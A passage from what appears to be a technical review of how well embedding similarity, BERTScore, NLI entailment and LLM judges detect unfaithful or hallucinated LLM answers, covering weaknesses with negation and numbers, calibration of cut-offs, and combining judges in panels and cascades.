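This result is worrying because the main reason to use entailment is to find unsupported claims. Williams's explanation is that a plausible addition gets a normal entailment score as long as it contradicts nothing in the record. But a good NLI model should label such an addition neutral and give it a low entailment probability. The problem may be this particular model, which had to read a whole trial record at once, although such models are trained on pairs of short texts. Its mean entailment probability was only 0.16 to 0.25, depending on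 the LLM, so it probably gave low scores to many supported sentences too.

One of Williams's correlations seems to have the wrong sign. Summaries with a higher average contradiction probability got *better* ratings for balanced reporting (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.66). Williams reads this as evidence that the contradiction score is sensitive to one-sided reporting, but 3 is the best rating on the scale, so one-sided summaries tended to have lower contradiction scores. Perhaps balanced summaries mention more mixed results, which a small NLI model misclassifies as contradictions.

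### The response-drift study

The largest of these studies found the weakest agreement. For *Response drift across frontier large language models*, Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues (2026) recruited 47 volunteers, who each asked each of ten LLMs 62 questions on reasoning, mathematics, coding, conversation, safety and professional knowledge. The volunteers rated every answer from 1 to 5 for how faithfully it reproduced the content of an expert's reference answer, which gave 29,140 ratings. The researchers converted these to a "deviation" between 0% (all ratings 5) and 100% (all ratings 1).

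Across the 620 combinations of model and question, answers with higher embedding similarity to the reference got slightly worse ratings. The correlation between similarity and deviation, where higher deviation means a worse rating, was 0.13. It was 0.12 for word overlap and 0.22 for the strongest of the similarity scores, also in the wrong direction. Statistical models that combined seven such features predicted the ratings less accurately than guessing the average rating every time.

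The disagreement between the volunteers' ratings and the similarity scores is hard to explain, because both come from comparing the same kinds of text. Random disagreement between raters can't be the reason, because Aledhari and colleagues report a reliability of 0.84 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and each combination's figure averages 47 ratings. They acknowledge that a good answer may get a low rating because it differs from a single reference, but such an answer should also get a low similarity score, so this doesn't explain the disagreement.

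The ratings themselves may be part of the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash had average ratings of about 3, while the other eight models, including GPT-5.2, had averages below 2. A 2 on the rating scale means "mostly unfaithful", which is surprisingly harsh for GPT-5.2's answers to mathematics and coding questions. The volunteers who rated the answers had also collected them by pasting each question into each chatbot. The researchers hid the models' names during the rating, but a volunteer might have remembered an answer or recognised a chatbot's style. If raters preferred some models for reasons other than content, comparing the texts could not reproduce their ratings.

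Aledhari and colleagues also point out that Claude and ChatGPT differ by 33.5 percentage points in deviation but by only 1.2 points in a combined similarity score. This comparison means little because similarity scores often occupy a narrow range, so the weak correlations are better evidence.

### Ranking systems instead of answers

Automatic scores did better in the hospital study by Soni and Demner-Fushman, which ranked whole systems. BERTScore had a Kendall correlation of 0.52 to 0.56 with the human ranking, which means it ordered roughly 77% of the pairs of systems as people did. AlignScore, which is closer to entailment, reached only 0.34 to 0.39 with the same reference answers from clinicians. The advantage that entailment had over similarity in DIVER-QA therefore does not always hold.

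The three raters, all medical students, chose the same label for only 40% of the 2,800 answers. Fleiss's kappa, which measures agreement among several raters after correcting for chance, was 0.35. But each system's rank is based on 300 ratings, which average out much of the disagreement. Ranking the systems with one rating per answer instead of all three gave nearly the same order, with a Kendall correlation of 0.96 between the two rankings.

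Nagl and colleagues' results also show how much averaging helps. They had too few human grades to rank the 12 LLMs, so they compared the automatic scores with their LLM judge. On the 15 exam cases, the correlations were:

| Score | Single solutions (Pearson) | Ranking of 12 LLMs (Spearman) |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| MoverScore | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| METEOR | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| BLEU | 0.58 | 0.69 |
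| BERTScore | 0.48 | 0.83 |

BERTScore was the weakest of the five scores on single solutions but nearly the best at ranking the LLMs. On a larger set of 581 published cases, its ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with the judge's, the highest of any score. Ranking these LLMs was fairly easy because their average marks from the judge were widely spread, from 36 to 62 out of 100.

Averaging can even reverse a result. In the response-drift study, the relation between embedding similarity and ratings was slightly negative across the 620 combinations, but the correlation calculated from the ten models' published averages is positive, at about 0.5. Claude and Gemini rank first and second on both measures. But Gemini and Qwen had nearly the same average similarity (0.817 and 0.815), although their deviations were 49% and 81%. Ten models are also too few for a precise estimate.

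### Why the results vary so much

Earlier research was just as inconsistent. *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris, 2025) reports that LLM evaluators usually agree best with people, but that other kinds of score agreed better in some studies. Its category of LLM evaluators includes BERT models trained on entailment and the answer-matching model BEM, so its conclusion doesn't mean that prompting a chatbot is always better than using an NLI model.

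Some of the variation in agreement comes from the kind of answer. When the reference is one name or number, both people and models can usually determine whether an answer contains it. A long answer can be right about some things and wrong about others, so a rater has to decide how much each part matters.

*From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) offers a rare comparison of how the same embedding model performs on short and long texts. Twelve LLMs answered 2,576 medical exam questions without seeing the answer choices. In a second task, the LLMs saw only the choices and tried to reconstruct the question. Claude Sonnet 5 judged whether each output matched the original. Embedding similarity predicted its verdicts with an AUC of 0.871 for answers, whose references averaged 3.4 words, and 0.734 for reconstructed questions, whose originals averaged 82 words. The AUC for word overlap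 fell further, from 0.835 to 0.631.

The two tasks differ in more than length, since two questions can test the same knowledge in different words. The verdicts also came from an LLM. A human expert agreed with 49 of 50 verdicts on answers, but saw each verdict and the LLM's reasons first, which may have encouraged agreement.

Agreement with human ratings depends as much on the reference as on the answer. In DIVER-QA, a short reference usually states the only acceptable fact. In the law exams, the graders and the automatic scores relied on the same reference solution, so both were likely to reward similar content. A reference answer to an open question is only one of many possible answers, so similarity to it is a less reliable sign of quality.

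A correlation also depends on how much the answers in the sample differ in quality. Suppose a score equals an answer's true quality plus random noise with a standard deviation of 10 points. If true quality has a standard deviation of 20 points, the correlation between score and quality is 20 / √(20² + 10²) = 0.89. If the answers are more alike and true quality has a standard deviation of only 5 points, the correlation falls to 5 / √(5² + 10²) = 0.45, even though the score is just as accurate.

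The same arithmetic explains why it is easier to rank systems. Averaging over 100 questions reduces the standard deviation of the noise from 10 points to 1. If the systems' true averages have a standard deviation of 5 points, the correlation is 5 / √(5² + 1²) = 0.98. But averaging reduces only random errors. A score that consistently favours long answers will still favour a system that writes them.

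Disagreement among raters also limits how well a score can match human ratings. Even if the score has no errors of its own, its expected correlation with the ratings can't exceed the square root of their reliability. In the law study, the average of three grades had a reliability of 0.84, so a perfect score could reach only about 0.92. That reliability implies about 0.64 for a single grader, which would lower the limit to 0.80. The highest and lowest of the three grades for a solution were 23.9 points apart on average, out of 100. Nagl and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 23 graders marked the same 15 law exams, and the highest and lowest grades for an exam were 6.5 points apart on average, on a scale from 0 to 18.

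Unreliable ratings can't fully explain the poor result for clinical-trial summaries. Williams had a single annotator rate them, so the reliability of the ratings is unknown. Even if it were only 0.5, a perfect metric could reach a correlation of 0.71, far above the observed 0.30.

### The practitioners' objection

*Are similarity metrics (BERTScore, ROUGE, etc.) useful for evaluating LLM outputs?* (2025), on the engineer Hamel Husain's website hamel.dev, says these metrics are not useful for most AI applications. It recommends reading a system's outputs, finding the errors that occur and writing a pass/fail check for each.

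The example is an assistant for estate agents. It might suggest viewings of homes that aren't available, which a few lines of code can catch by looking up the listing. It might also confuse one type of client with another, which an LLM judge can check. A similarity score would catch neither error. The page also criticises vendors for promoting ready-made metrics that create unnecessary work for engineers. It still recommends embedding similarity for search and for measuring how varied a system's outputs are.

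The objection is strongest for developers who want to improve one product. They need to know which answers are wrong and why, and similarity scores were unreliable on single answers even in the more favourable studies. The page contains no measurements, but the weak correlations in the 2026 studies broadly support the objection.

Reference answers can save work for developers who want to choose among many systems. In the hospital study, clinicians wrote 100 reference answers, while raters had to judge 2,800 system answers. Developers can reuse the references for each new system with almost no extra work, and BERTScore's ranking was good enough to identify many of the weaker systems. Choosing between closely matched systems would still require human ratings or a capable LLM judge.

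A score must compare the right pair of texts to rank systems even roughly. In the hospital study, BLEU between the answers and the clinical note correlated negatively with the raters' ranking of how well the systems answered patients' questions, and it put about 70% of the pairs of systems in the wrong order. The raters also recorded whether each answer used evidence from the note, and the same score had a correlation of 0.31 to 0.44 with the ranking on that criterion.

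## Errors that keep the wording and change the facts

Some of the worst errors in an answer change only a word or a digit. "Harwick library is not open on Saturdays" adds one word to the correct answer, "Harwick library is open on Saturdays", but it would keep visitors away. The correct paraphrase "You can visit the Harwick branch on a Saturday" shares far fewer words with that answer. A score that mainly follows wording will rank the false sentence above the paraphrase.

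Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, measured token overlap in a small set of instructions. Versions with the opposite meaning shared about 72% of their distinct tokens with the original, compared with about 6% for faithful restatements.

Sentence embeddings follow wording partly because of their training. Most training rewards a model for placing texts with the same overall meaning close together, which it can do well even if a "not" or a digit barely affects the embedding. In BERTScore, a changed word is only one token among many, and its vector is similar to that of the word it replaced because the surrounding words are the same.

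### Negation

*Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compares the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a negated version and with a paraphrase, "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity", which people had rated as almost equivalent to the headline. Across nine embedding models, the headline's cosine similarity was 0.82 to 0.95 with the paraphrase and 0.93 to 0.97 with the negated version. The negated version scored higher in eight models and tied in the ninth.

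Cao then tested sentence pairs with human similarity ratings, rescaled to a 0–1 range. Averaged over the models, the first sentence was closer to its own negation than to the other sentence in 52% of pairs rated between 0.6 and 0.8, and in about 23% of pairs rated above 0.8. So the models usually ranked close paraphrases above negations, but a correct answer that differed in a few details was as likely as not to score below a contradiction.

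A "not" may affect similarity even less in a long sentence. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two long sentences about a grant programme that differ only in the words "very well". Their cosine similarity was 0.96, and negating one of them raised it to 0.98. In an example from *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multiple Tasks in Bioinformatics NLP with Prompting* (2025), a reference answer was nearly as similar to its own negation as to the LLM's conclusion.

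Frias examined software that developers already use. One program compares a rewritten instruction with the original and raises an alarm if the cosine similarity falls below 0.60. It missed all 56 rewrites that changed the meaning, and the lowest similarity among them was 0.832. Changing "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" left the similarity at 0.96. The program did worst with weakened obligations ("must" to "should") and changed quantities, not with negations.

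The same audit covers a tool in LlamaIndex, a software library for building RAG systems. The tool accepts an answer if its similarity to the reference answer is at least 0.8. On Frias's test texts, it accepted between 42.5% and 85% of wrong answers, depending on the embedding model.

Negation does affect the better models' embeddings, but differences in wording usually change the cosine more. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases that shared equally many words with the original, the two best embedding models separated them with an AUC of 0.79 to 0.90. Without this matching, the AUC was 0 in 13 of 18 comparisons, which means that every reversal scored higher than every paraphrase. The evidence is limited, since each comparison used only ten pairs of each kind and one person labelled them.

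Cao's remedy also suggests that the embeddings already contain information about negation. It leaves the embedding model unchanged and gives more weight to the vector entries that best separate paraphrases from negations, which improved results considerably. Cao recommends using the weights only for tasks where negation matters, and not for search, which depends more on topic. In *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems*, Anschütz, Lozano and Groh (2023) trained BLEURT further on negated sentences. The new version did far better on negations and about as well as before on other errors.

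### Numbers

Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, tested 13 embedding models on 1,000 artificial financial questions. Each question had two candidate answers that were identical except for the number. For "Who owns over 15% of the company?", one answer gave the investor a 20% stake and the other a 5% stake. Across models and number formats, the correct answer was closer to the question only 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Models built on LLMs averaged 56% and smaller ones 51%. The best result was 74%, for numbers such as 0.8, while four-digit numbers averaged 50%.

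Passing this test requires comparing numbers as well as encoding them. A vector could encode "5%" perfectly and still be close to the question, because ordinary training doesn't teach the model to check whether 5 is over 15. Both answers are also equally relevant to the question, so the result is a problem only if a developer treats similarity to the question as a sign that the answer is correct.

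*FinNuE* (Huang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) shows a similar weakness in BERTScore. Two sentences reporting revenue increases of 2% and 20% scored 0.97. "Revenue increased by 4%" even scored higher against "Revenue increased by 40%" (0.976) than against "Revenue increased by 3.56%" (0.964). One reason is that the tokenizer splits "3.56" into "3", "." and "56", which adds tokens that have no good match. "4" and "40" are single tokens in the same position, and greedy matching pairs them.

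Huang and colleagues altered numbers in thousands of financial sentences. Among the altered versions of a sentence, BERTScore usually ranked the one whose number was closest to the original above the one whose number was farthest from it. It did so in 92% of cases when the changes were random and in 83% when they followed rules such as adding a decimal or shifting a date. So BERTScore responds to the size of a change when everything else stays the same.

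BERTScore did much worse when the changes were in different sentences, giving the smaller change the higher score in 67% of cases with random changes and 48% with rule-based ones. Using a BERT model trained on financial texts made almost no difference. Some of the supposed mistakes are reasonable, because the test measures changes in absolute terms and so counts going from $1,000 to $1,010 as a larger change than going from $2 to $9. Still, the scores don't mean the same thing from one sentence to the next, which is a problem for a developer who applies one threshold to many answers.

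BERTScore can also penalise a correct number. Zhang and colleagues report that it did not match "5ft 11in" with "1.80 metres", which is the same height, and gave a low score to a correct translation.

### Why some tests find the problem and others don't

In other tests, BERTScore seems to catch these errors reliably. In *DEMETR*, Karpinska, Raj and colleagues (2022) inserted a single error into each of a set of machine translations. BERTScore was lower for the damaged version 98% of the time, including for the group of errors that contains wrong numbers, negations and replaced names. BLEU was lower for the damaged version 79% of the time across all errors.

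However, the drop in score was often tiny. Karpinska and colleagues expressed it as a fraction of the drop caused by deleting the whole translation. On this scale, a wrong number lowered the score by 0.044 and a pronoun of the wrong gender lowered it by 0.067. Putting the sentence in lower case, a harmless change of style, lowered it by 0.33, over seven times as much as the wrong number.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, damaged whole sets of texts by increasing amounts and checked whether the average score kept falling. BERTScore passed the tests with negated sentences and swapped names. It failed when the researchers cut off the ends of summaries, because precision rose as recall fell, so F1 didn't drop. They also searched automatically for edits that BERTScore would miss. In one sentence, changing "seven" coworkers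 to "eight" raised the score by 0.28%, but edits of this kind didn't fool BERTScore consistently across the dataset.

Both studies compare a text with a damaged copy of itself. An evaluator normally has no undamaged copy and has to compare answers that also differ in wording. Hanna and Bojar (2021) came closer to that situation in *A Fine-Grained Analysis of BERTScore*. For each German sentence, they had a faulty machine translation, a corrected version of it and an independent human translation.

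With the human translation as the reference, the corrected version scored higher than the faulty one in 97% to 100% of cases, depending on the type of error. When the corrected version was the reference, the faulty translation shared most of the reference's wording, and the correct human translation scored higher than the faulty one in only 44% to 50% of cases for every type of error except untranslated words (73%). BLEU did even worse, at under 13%.

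Similarly, an LLM answer that copies the wording of the librarian's reference but gives the wrong Saturday hours may well outscore a correct answer that is worded differently. The risk is greatest when some of the systems being compared tend to imitate the reference's style.

### Entailment from shared words

An NLI model seems better suited to these errors because it processes both texts together and is trained to label contradictions. But it can also rely too much on shared words. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen built a test set called HANS to show this in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019). In every HANS example, the hypothesis uses only words from the premise, and in half of them the premise doesn't entail the hypothesis. For instance, "The doctor was paid by the actor" doesn't entail "The doctor paid the actor".

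McCoy and colleagues tested four models trained on MultiNLI. The best, based on BERT, was 84% accurate on MultiNLI's test set. On HANS, the models labelled nearly everything as entailment, so they were almost always right when that was the correct label but, in most cases, less than 10% accurate when it wasn't.

BERT scored 0% when the hypothesis swapped subject and object, as in "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". It also scored 0% when the hypothesis was the main clause of a conditional sentence. A model with this weakness could judge that "If the council approves the budget, the library will open on Sundays" entails "The library will open on Sundays". Linguists who took a portion of the test were 97% accurate, and crowd workers were 76% accurate.

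The training data encourages the shortcut. Among the MultiNLI examples with this kind of word overlap, 2,158 are entailment and only 261 are not. About half of those 261 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, so a model can handle them with a second shortcut, treating "not" as a sign of contradiction. This might help it catch a simple negation, but not swapped names.

Better training data largely fixed the problem on HANS. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 examples of the same kinds, about 8% of the size of MultiNLI, and most of the models then did very well. BERT's accuracy on MultiNLI didn't fall. The improvement carried over only partly to sentence types that they had left out of training. After training on many passive sentences that didn't entail the hypothesis, BERT wrongly rejected every passive sentence that did.

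Later training sets such as VitaminC, which contains pairs of near-identical sentences, work against the same shortcut. But adding VitaminC to MultiNLI helped SummaC only slightly. In Frias's audit, an NLI model separated faithful rewrites from altered ones with an AUC of 0.83 on one set of texts but only 0.53 on a separately written set. The second set had 40 rewrites, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.36 to 0.71, so the model may have been somewhat better than chance.

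The effect of relying on word overlap depends on which text is the premise. If the source is the premise, an ungrounded claim looks supported because it reuses the source's words. If the answer is the premise, it gets credit for a required fact because it contains the right words, even though it arranges them wrongly.

### The Semantic Illusion

In December 2025, Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, argued that neither embeddings nor entailment can reliably detect the hallucinations that LLMs really produce. The study uses three scores, each of which compares a response with the retrieved documents. A higher score means that a hallucination is more likely:

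1. The *embedding score* is 1 minus the highest cosine similarity between the response and any document.
2. The *entailment score* finds the highest entailment probability that any document gives to each sentence, takes the lowest of these values and subtracts it from 1.
3. The *token score* is the share of the response's content words whose best match in the documents has a similarity below 0.3.

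The main detector averages the three. To choose its cut-off, Sinha used *split conformal calibration*, which sets a cut-off on one group of labelled examples so that it catches a chosen share of new ones. The method sorts the scores of n known hallucinations from lowest to highest. If α is the share that the detector may miss, the cut-off is the score at position

k = ⌈(n + 1)α⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 hallucinations and α = 0.05, k is 5, so the detector flags every response that scores at least as high as the fifth-lowest hallucination. A new hallucination of the same kind is equally likely to fall at any of 100 positions in the ranking, and only five of them are below the cut-off. The detector should therefore catch about 95% of new hallucinations.

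The method makes no promise about faithful responses. If their scores overlap with those of hallucinations, the cut-off may have to be so low that the detector flags nearly everything. Sinha therefore counted how many faithful responses it flagged:

| Dataset | Unfaithful responses | Hallucinations caught | Faithful responses wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Answers swapped between questions | 96% | 0% |
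| HaluEval | False answers by ChatGPT, paired with correct ones | 95% | 100% |
| RAGTruth | Answers, summaries and descriptions of data by six LLMs | 95% | 88% |
| WikiBio | Biographies by GPT-3 with errors marked by people | 97% | 50% |

Swapped answers are easy to detect because they are about a different topic. Sinha argues that real hallucinations keep the topic and style of a faithful response, which makes them look supported.

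Sinha also tried other methods on HaluEval:

| Method | Hallucinations caught | Faithful responses wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment score alone (BART trained on MultiNLI) | 94% | 100% |
| Embeddings (OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large) | 95% | 100% |
| Cross-encoder trained for search | 95% | 99% |
| Two NLI models combined | 93% | 57% |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 67% | 7% |

Sinha concludes that the task is solvable through reasoning but that embeddings can't access the necessary information.

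### How much of the argument holds

These percentages look so bad largely because the catch rate is high. A detector that flagged responses at random would have to flag 95% of the faithful ones to catch 95% of hallucinations. If scores for faithful and hallucinated responses follow normal distributions with equal spread, even a fairly good detector, with an AUC of 0.80, would flag roughly two-thirds of faithful responses at this catch rate. The best single metrics in *TRUE* reached about that AUC.

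The comparison also favored the judge, since it caught only 67% of the hallucinations. Sinha addresses this by estimating how embeddings would do at the same detection rate. They would still flag about 78% of faithful responses, compared with the judge's 7%. This is the strongest evidence in the study, because random guessing would flag only 67% of them. It also contradicts Sinha's statement that embeddings flag more than 90% of faithful responses at every setting.

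The gap between the entailment models and the judge is much smaller in balanced accuracy than in false positive rate (57% against 7%). The two combined NLI models caught 93% of hallucinations, which gives them a balanced accuracy of about 68%, compared with the judge's 80%. They were therefore worse than the judge but clearly better than chance. The result also doesn't show that written reasoning is necessary, because the prompt told the judge, GPT-4o-mini, to reply with a single word.

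The entailment score by itself was a weak test of NLI. It used an old general-purpose model trained on MultiNLI, the dataset from which McCoy and colleagues' models learned to rely on shared words. It also took the minimum over all sentences, so one wrongly rejected sentence could cause a faithful response to be flagged. Finally, it left out the question, which an NLI model may need to interpret a short answer.

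HaluEval is also a questionable sample of real hallucinations. Its developers asked ChatGPT to write plausible false answers for the pairs. These make a hard test, but they don't show what mistakes an LLM makes when asked for a correct answer. RAGTruth is better evidence because its errors arose in ordinary responses. Sinha's detector did little better than chance on RAGTruth, although the 88% comes from only 65 faithful responses (95% confidence interval 77% to 95%).

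The WikiBio result shows less than Sinha concludes. Hallucinations have higher average scores than faithful responses in both datasets: 0.162 against 0.066 on WikiBio, and 0.332 against 0.302 on HaluEval. This contradicts Sinha's claim that the scores run in opposite directions on the two datasets. About 92% of the 238 biographies contain hallucinations, which leaves only around 19 faithful ones, so the 50% figure is very imprecise.

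Sinha uses the supposed reversal to argue that hallucinations become harder to detect as models improve, because newer models invent more plausible details. The datasets differ in too many other ways to support that conclusion. In RAGTruth, where the models did the same kinds of task, the share of faithful responses wrongly flagged was nearly the same for OpenAI's models (89%), Mistral (88%) and Llama 2 (86%).

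The main evidence against extending the conclusion to entailment in general is that trained grounding checkers, which work much like NLI models, do well on RAGTruth. MiniCheck-7B has a balanced accuracy of 84% and nimble-v4-max has 90.5%, although they judge single claims there, which is easier than finding any error in a whole response.

Sinha's claim therefore holds for embeddings. High cosine similarity between an answer and its source is no evidence that the answer is grounded, and the tests with negations and numbers show why. For entailment, the study shows only that an old NLI model with a crude scoring rule can fail completely. A developer who wants to catch a wrong opening time can still use an entailment-style check if the model was trained on near-identical texts with different facts and detects such errors well.

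## Setting thresholds, combining scores and optimising for them

Even a good checker returns only a score, so a developer has to choose a cut-off before using it to block answers or count errors. The right cut-off depends on what the scores mean on the developer's own data, how common unsupported claims are there, and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

### Why 0.5 is rarely the right cut-off

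Entailment probabilities are often not *calibrated*, so they don't match the share of claims that are really supported. The usual measure of the mismatch is the *expected calibration error* (ECE), which sorts n predictions into groups by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of predictions in group m.

*Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (do Rosario and Atef, 2026) tested the decision model Jev on 495 claims from LLM-AggreFact and found large gaps between its probabilities and the annotators' labels. Jev gave roughly 50 claims a probability of support of about 0.05, but annotators had labelled 29% of them as supported.

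*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) compared five decision models on six datasets and found all of them overconfident on average. The dataset explained 58% of the variation in overconfidence and the model only 15%, so a model that is well calibrated on one company's documents may be badly calibrated on another's.

The best cut-off also varies between datasets. When Sinha used split conformal calibration to catch about 95% of hallucinations, the cut-off was 0.474 on Natural Questions and 0.060 on HaluEval. With a fixed cut-off of 0.5, BERTScore rejected most of the correct answers in DIVER-QA.

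Moving the cut-off reduces one kind of error but increases the other. In Liu and colleagues' test on 2,675 responses from RAGTruth, Perplexity's Decider missed 31.5% of the hallucinated responses and wrongly flagged only 3.2% of the others. A developer could catch more hallucinations by flagging responses at a lower probability of hallucination.

### Choosing a cut-off on labelled examples

Developers normally set a threshold by having people label a sample of the system's own answers, computing the score for each answer and trying every possible cut-off. They keep the cut-off that does best on a chosen measure, such as balanced accuracy.

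If the probabilities are calibrated, the costs of the two mistakes determine the cut-off. Let a be the cost of accepting an unsupported claim, b the cost of flagging a supported one, and p the probability of support. Accepting the claim has an expected cost of (1 − p)a and flagging it has an expected cost of pb, so the developer should accept it when

p > a / (a + b)

The cut-off is 0.9 if showing a user an invented fee is nine times as bad as sending a correct fee for review, and 0.5 if the two errors are equally bad.

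The sample needs enough unsupported claims, which can be scarce. If 10% of claims are unsupported, 300 labels yield about 30. A catch rate of 67% measured on 30 claims has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points.

The developer also has to test the threshold on examples that played no part in choosing it. Do Rosario and Atef measured how much this matters for a system that used Jev's confidence to decide which claims to pass to a stronger model. When they chose the confidence threshold on the same 495 claims that they scored, balanced accuracy was 75.8%. When they chose it on four-fifths of the claims and scored the rest, rotating through the sample, it was 74.1%. The choice was also unstable. Over 1,000 repetitions, they chose one threshold 669 times and a much stricter one 253 times. Applied to the whole sample, the first would send 17% of claims to the stronger model and the second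 65%.

### Platt scaling and isotonic regression

Two common methods use labelled examples to turn raw scores into calibrated probabilities. *Platt scaling* fits an S-shaped curve to the scores:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(As + B)))

Here s is the raw score, and Platt scaling fits A and B to make the observed labels as likely as possible. With invented values of A = 4 and B = −3, a raw score of 0.9 becomes 0.65 and a raw score of 0.75 becomes 0.5. Because it fits only two numbers, it works with fairly few examples, but it does badly if the true relation isn't S-shaped.

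*Isotonic regression* assumes only that a higher score never means a lower probability. Suppose four equally large groups of claims have raw scores of 0.2, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and 10%, 60%, 40% and 90% of them are supported. The middle two percentages fall as the score rises, so the method merges those groups and gives both a probability of 0.5. It can follow any rising pattern but needs more data, because it can fit steps that are only chance variation.

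Platt scaling and isotonic regression don't make a checker better at telling supported claims from unsupported ones. Platt scaling ranks the claims in the same order as before (as long as the slope A is positive), and isotonic regression can only add ties. Both also assume that new data will resemble the labelled sample, including in the share of unsupported claims.

### How the base rate changes the value of a flag

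Suppose a checker catches 67% of unsupported claims and accepts 89% of supported ones, roughly the rates that Hobbs and Hinson measured for two commercial decision models. Here is what happens with 1,000 claims when 100 or 300 of them are unsupported:

| | 100 unsupported | 300 unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims caught | 67 | 201 |
| Supported claims wrongly flagged | 99 | 77 |
| All flags | 166 | 278 |
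| Share of flags that are right | 40% | 72% |
| Unsupported claims among those accepted | 33 of 834 (4%) | 99 of 722 (14%) |

The checker's balanced accuracy is 78% in both columns, but a reviewer would find most of its flags wrong in the first and most of them right in the second. If a developer improves the LLM so that it invents less, a smaller share of the same checker's flags will be correct, and a larger share of its approvals will be.

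The share of flagged claims is also a biased estimate of the error rate. In the first column it is 16.6%, although only 10% of claims are unsupported. If the developer knows the checker's two rates, a simple correction recovers the truth:

true rate = (flagged share − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate)

For the first column, this gives (0.166 − 0.11) / (0.67 − 0.11) = 0.10. The correction works only if the rates hold for the new data, and they can vary widely between datasets. One of the decision models in Hobbs and Hinson's test caught 84% of the unsupported claims in FactCheck-GPT but only 37% of those in AggreFact-CNN.

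### Training a small classifier on several scores

*HALT-RAG* (Goswami and Kurra, 2025) split the source and the response into windows of 320 tokens and ran two NLI models on pairs of windows. A small classifier then combined the highest and average probabilities with simple measures of word overlap and length. Its output was calibrated with Platt scaling for answers to questions, and with isotonic regression for summaries and dialogue.

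They chose the cut-off with the highest F1 among those at which at least 70% of flags were right. These are the results on HaluEval:

| Task | Cut-off | Flags that are right | Hallucinations caught | ECE | Flags that are right after abstaining on about 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 0.377 | 71% | 85% | 0.011 | 80% |
| Answers to questions | 0.395 | 98% | 97% | 0.005 | 99.8% |
| Dialogue | 0.421 | 71% | 78% | 0.013 | 78% |

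In the last column, the system leaves its lowest-confidence responses undecided so that people can check them. This helps, but the results in the other columns are better than a developer should expect. Goswami and Kurra seem to have fitted the calibration on the same predictions they used to measure its error, and isotonic regression fits the data it is trained on almost perfectly.

The 70% floor also depends on the share of hallucinated responses, which is half in HaluEval. The figures for summaries imply that the system wrongly flags about 34% of faithful ones. If only a tenth of summaries were hallucinated, about 22% of its flags would be correct.

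Answer length may explain why the result on questions was near-perfect even though Sinha's imitation of the ensemble wrongly flagged 57% of HaluEval's faithful responses. Correct answers to HaluEval's questions are often a few words long, while ChatGPT's false ones tend to be full sentences, and HALT-RAG's classifier could use length directly.

### Panels and shared mistakes

Combining judges helps most when they make different mistakes. If three judges each miss 20% of unsupported claims independently, a majority vote misses only about 10%, but it still misses 20% if they all miss the same claims. Real judges fall between these two cases. In Do Rosario and Atef's sample, Jev and the frontier model GPT-6 Astra were both wrong on 66 claims, compared with about 22 if their errors had been independent.

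*JuryProbe* (2026) proposes measuring this risk in advance by giving a panel deliberately corrupted claims and checking whether its members miss the same ones. If they do, their agreement is weak evidence that a claim is true.

Liu and colleagues tested majority voting among the three best decision models for each of five types of hallucination. The vote beat the best single model by about one point on two types and did worse on the other three, including RAGTruth. A vote gives every model equal weight, so two weak models can outvote a strong one. Calling the third model only when the first two disagree gives the same verdicts at about half the cost.

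RAIM, a method by Onofri and Di Pietro (2026), learns the weights instead. According to Hobbs and Hinson, it combines ten open-weight models of 4 to 9 billion parameters with logistic regression, and uses the models' outputs to test whether the panel will beat its best member. On eight benchmarks, its balanced accuracy was about 2.9 points below a frontier judge's, at about 1/64 of the price.

### Passing uncertain cases to a stronger model

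A *cascade* runs a cheap model on every claim and sends those with low-confidence verdicts to an expensive model. Do Rosario and Atef took the larger of p and 1 − p as Jev's confidence. They accepted Jev's verdict if its confidence was above a threshold and otherwise used GPT-6 Astra's. As a control, they sent a similar share of claims, chosen at random, to GPT-6 Astra.

| Method | Balanced accuracy | Unsupported claims accepted | Cost per 1,000 claims |
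|---|---|---|---|
| Jev alone | 73.3% | 23.2% | $0.05 |
| GPT-6 Astra alone | 73.8% | 14.1% | $8.93 |
| Cascade, 30% passed on | 74.1% | 19.2% | $2.92 |
| Random choice, 31% passed on | 73.4% | not reported | $2.81 |
| Passing on exactly Jev's mistakes (20%) | 82.9% | 12.1% | $1.60 |

The cascade cost a third as much as GPT-6 Astra, but so did choosing at random which claims to send to the expensive model, because the cost depends almost entirely on how many are sent. Using confidence to pick the right claims should instead raise accuracy. It beat random choice at all six budgets that Do Rosario and Atef tried, by 0.65 to 2.51 points, but with 495 claims these gains could be due to chance. The cascade cost 61 times as much as Jev alone and was 0.8 points more accurate (95% confidence interval −3.4 to 4.9).

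The gain is small partly because a model can be good at judging claims even when its confidence is a poor guide to which of its verdicts are wrong. Jev's probability separated supported from unsupported claims with an AUC of 0.868, but its confidence separated correct from wrong verdicts with an AUC of only 0.722. The last row of the table shows how much a better signal of wrong verdicts could add.

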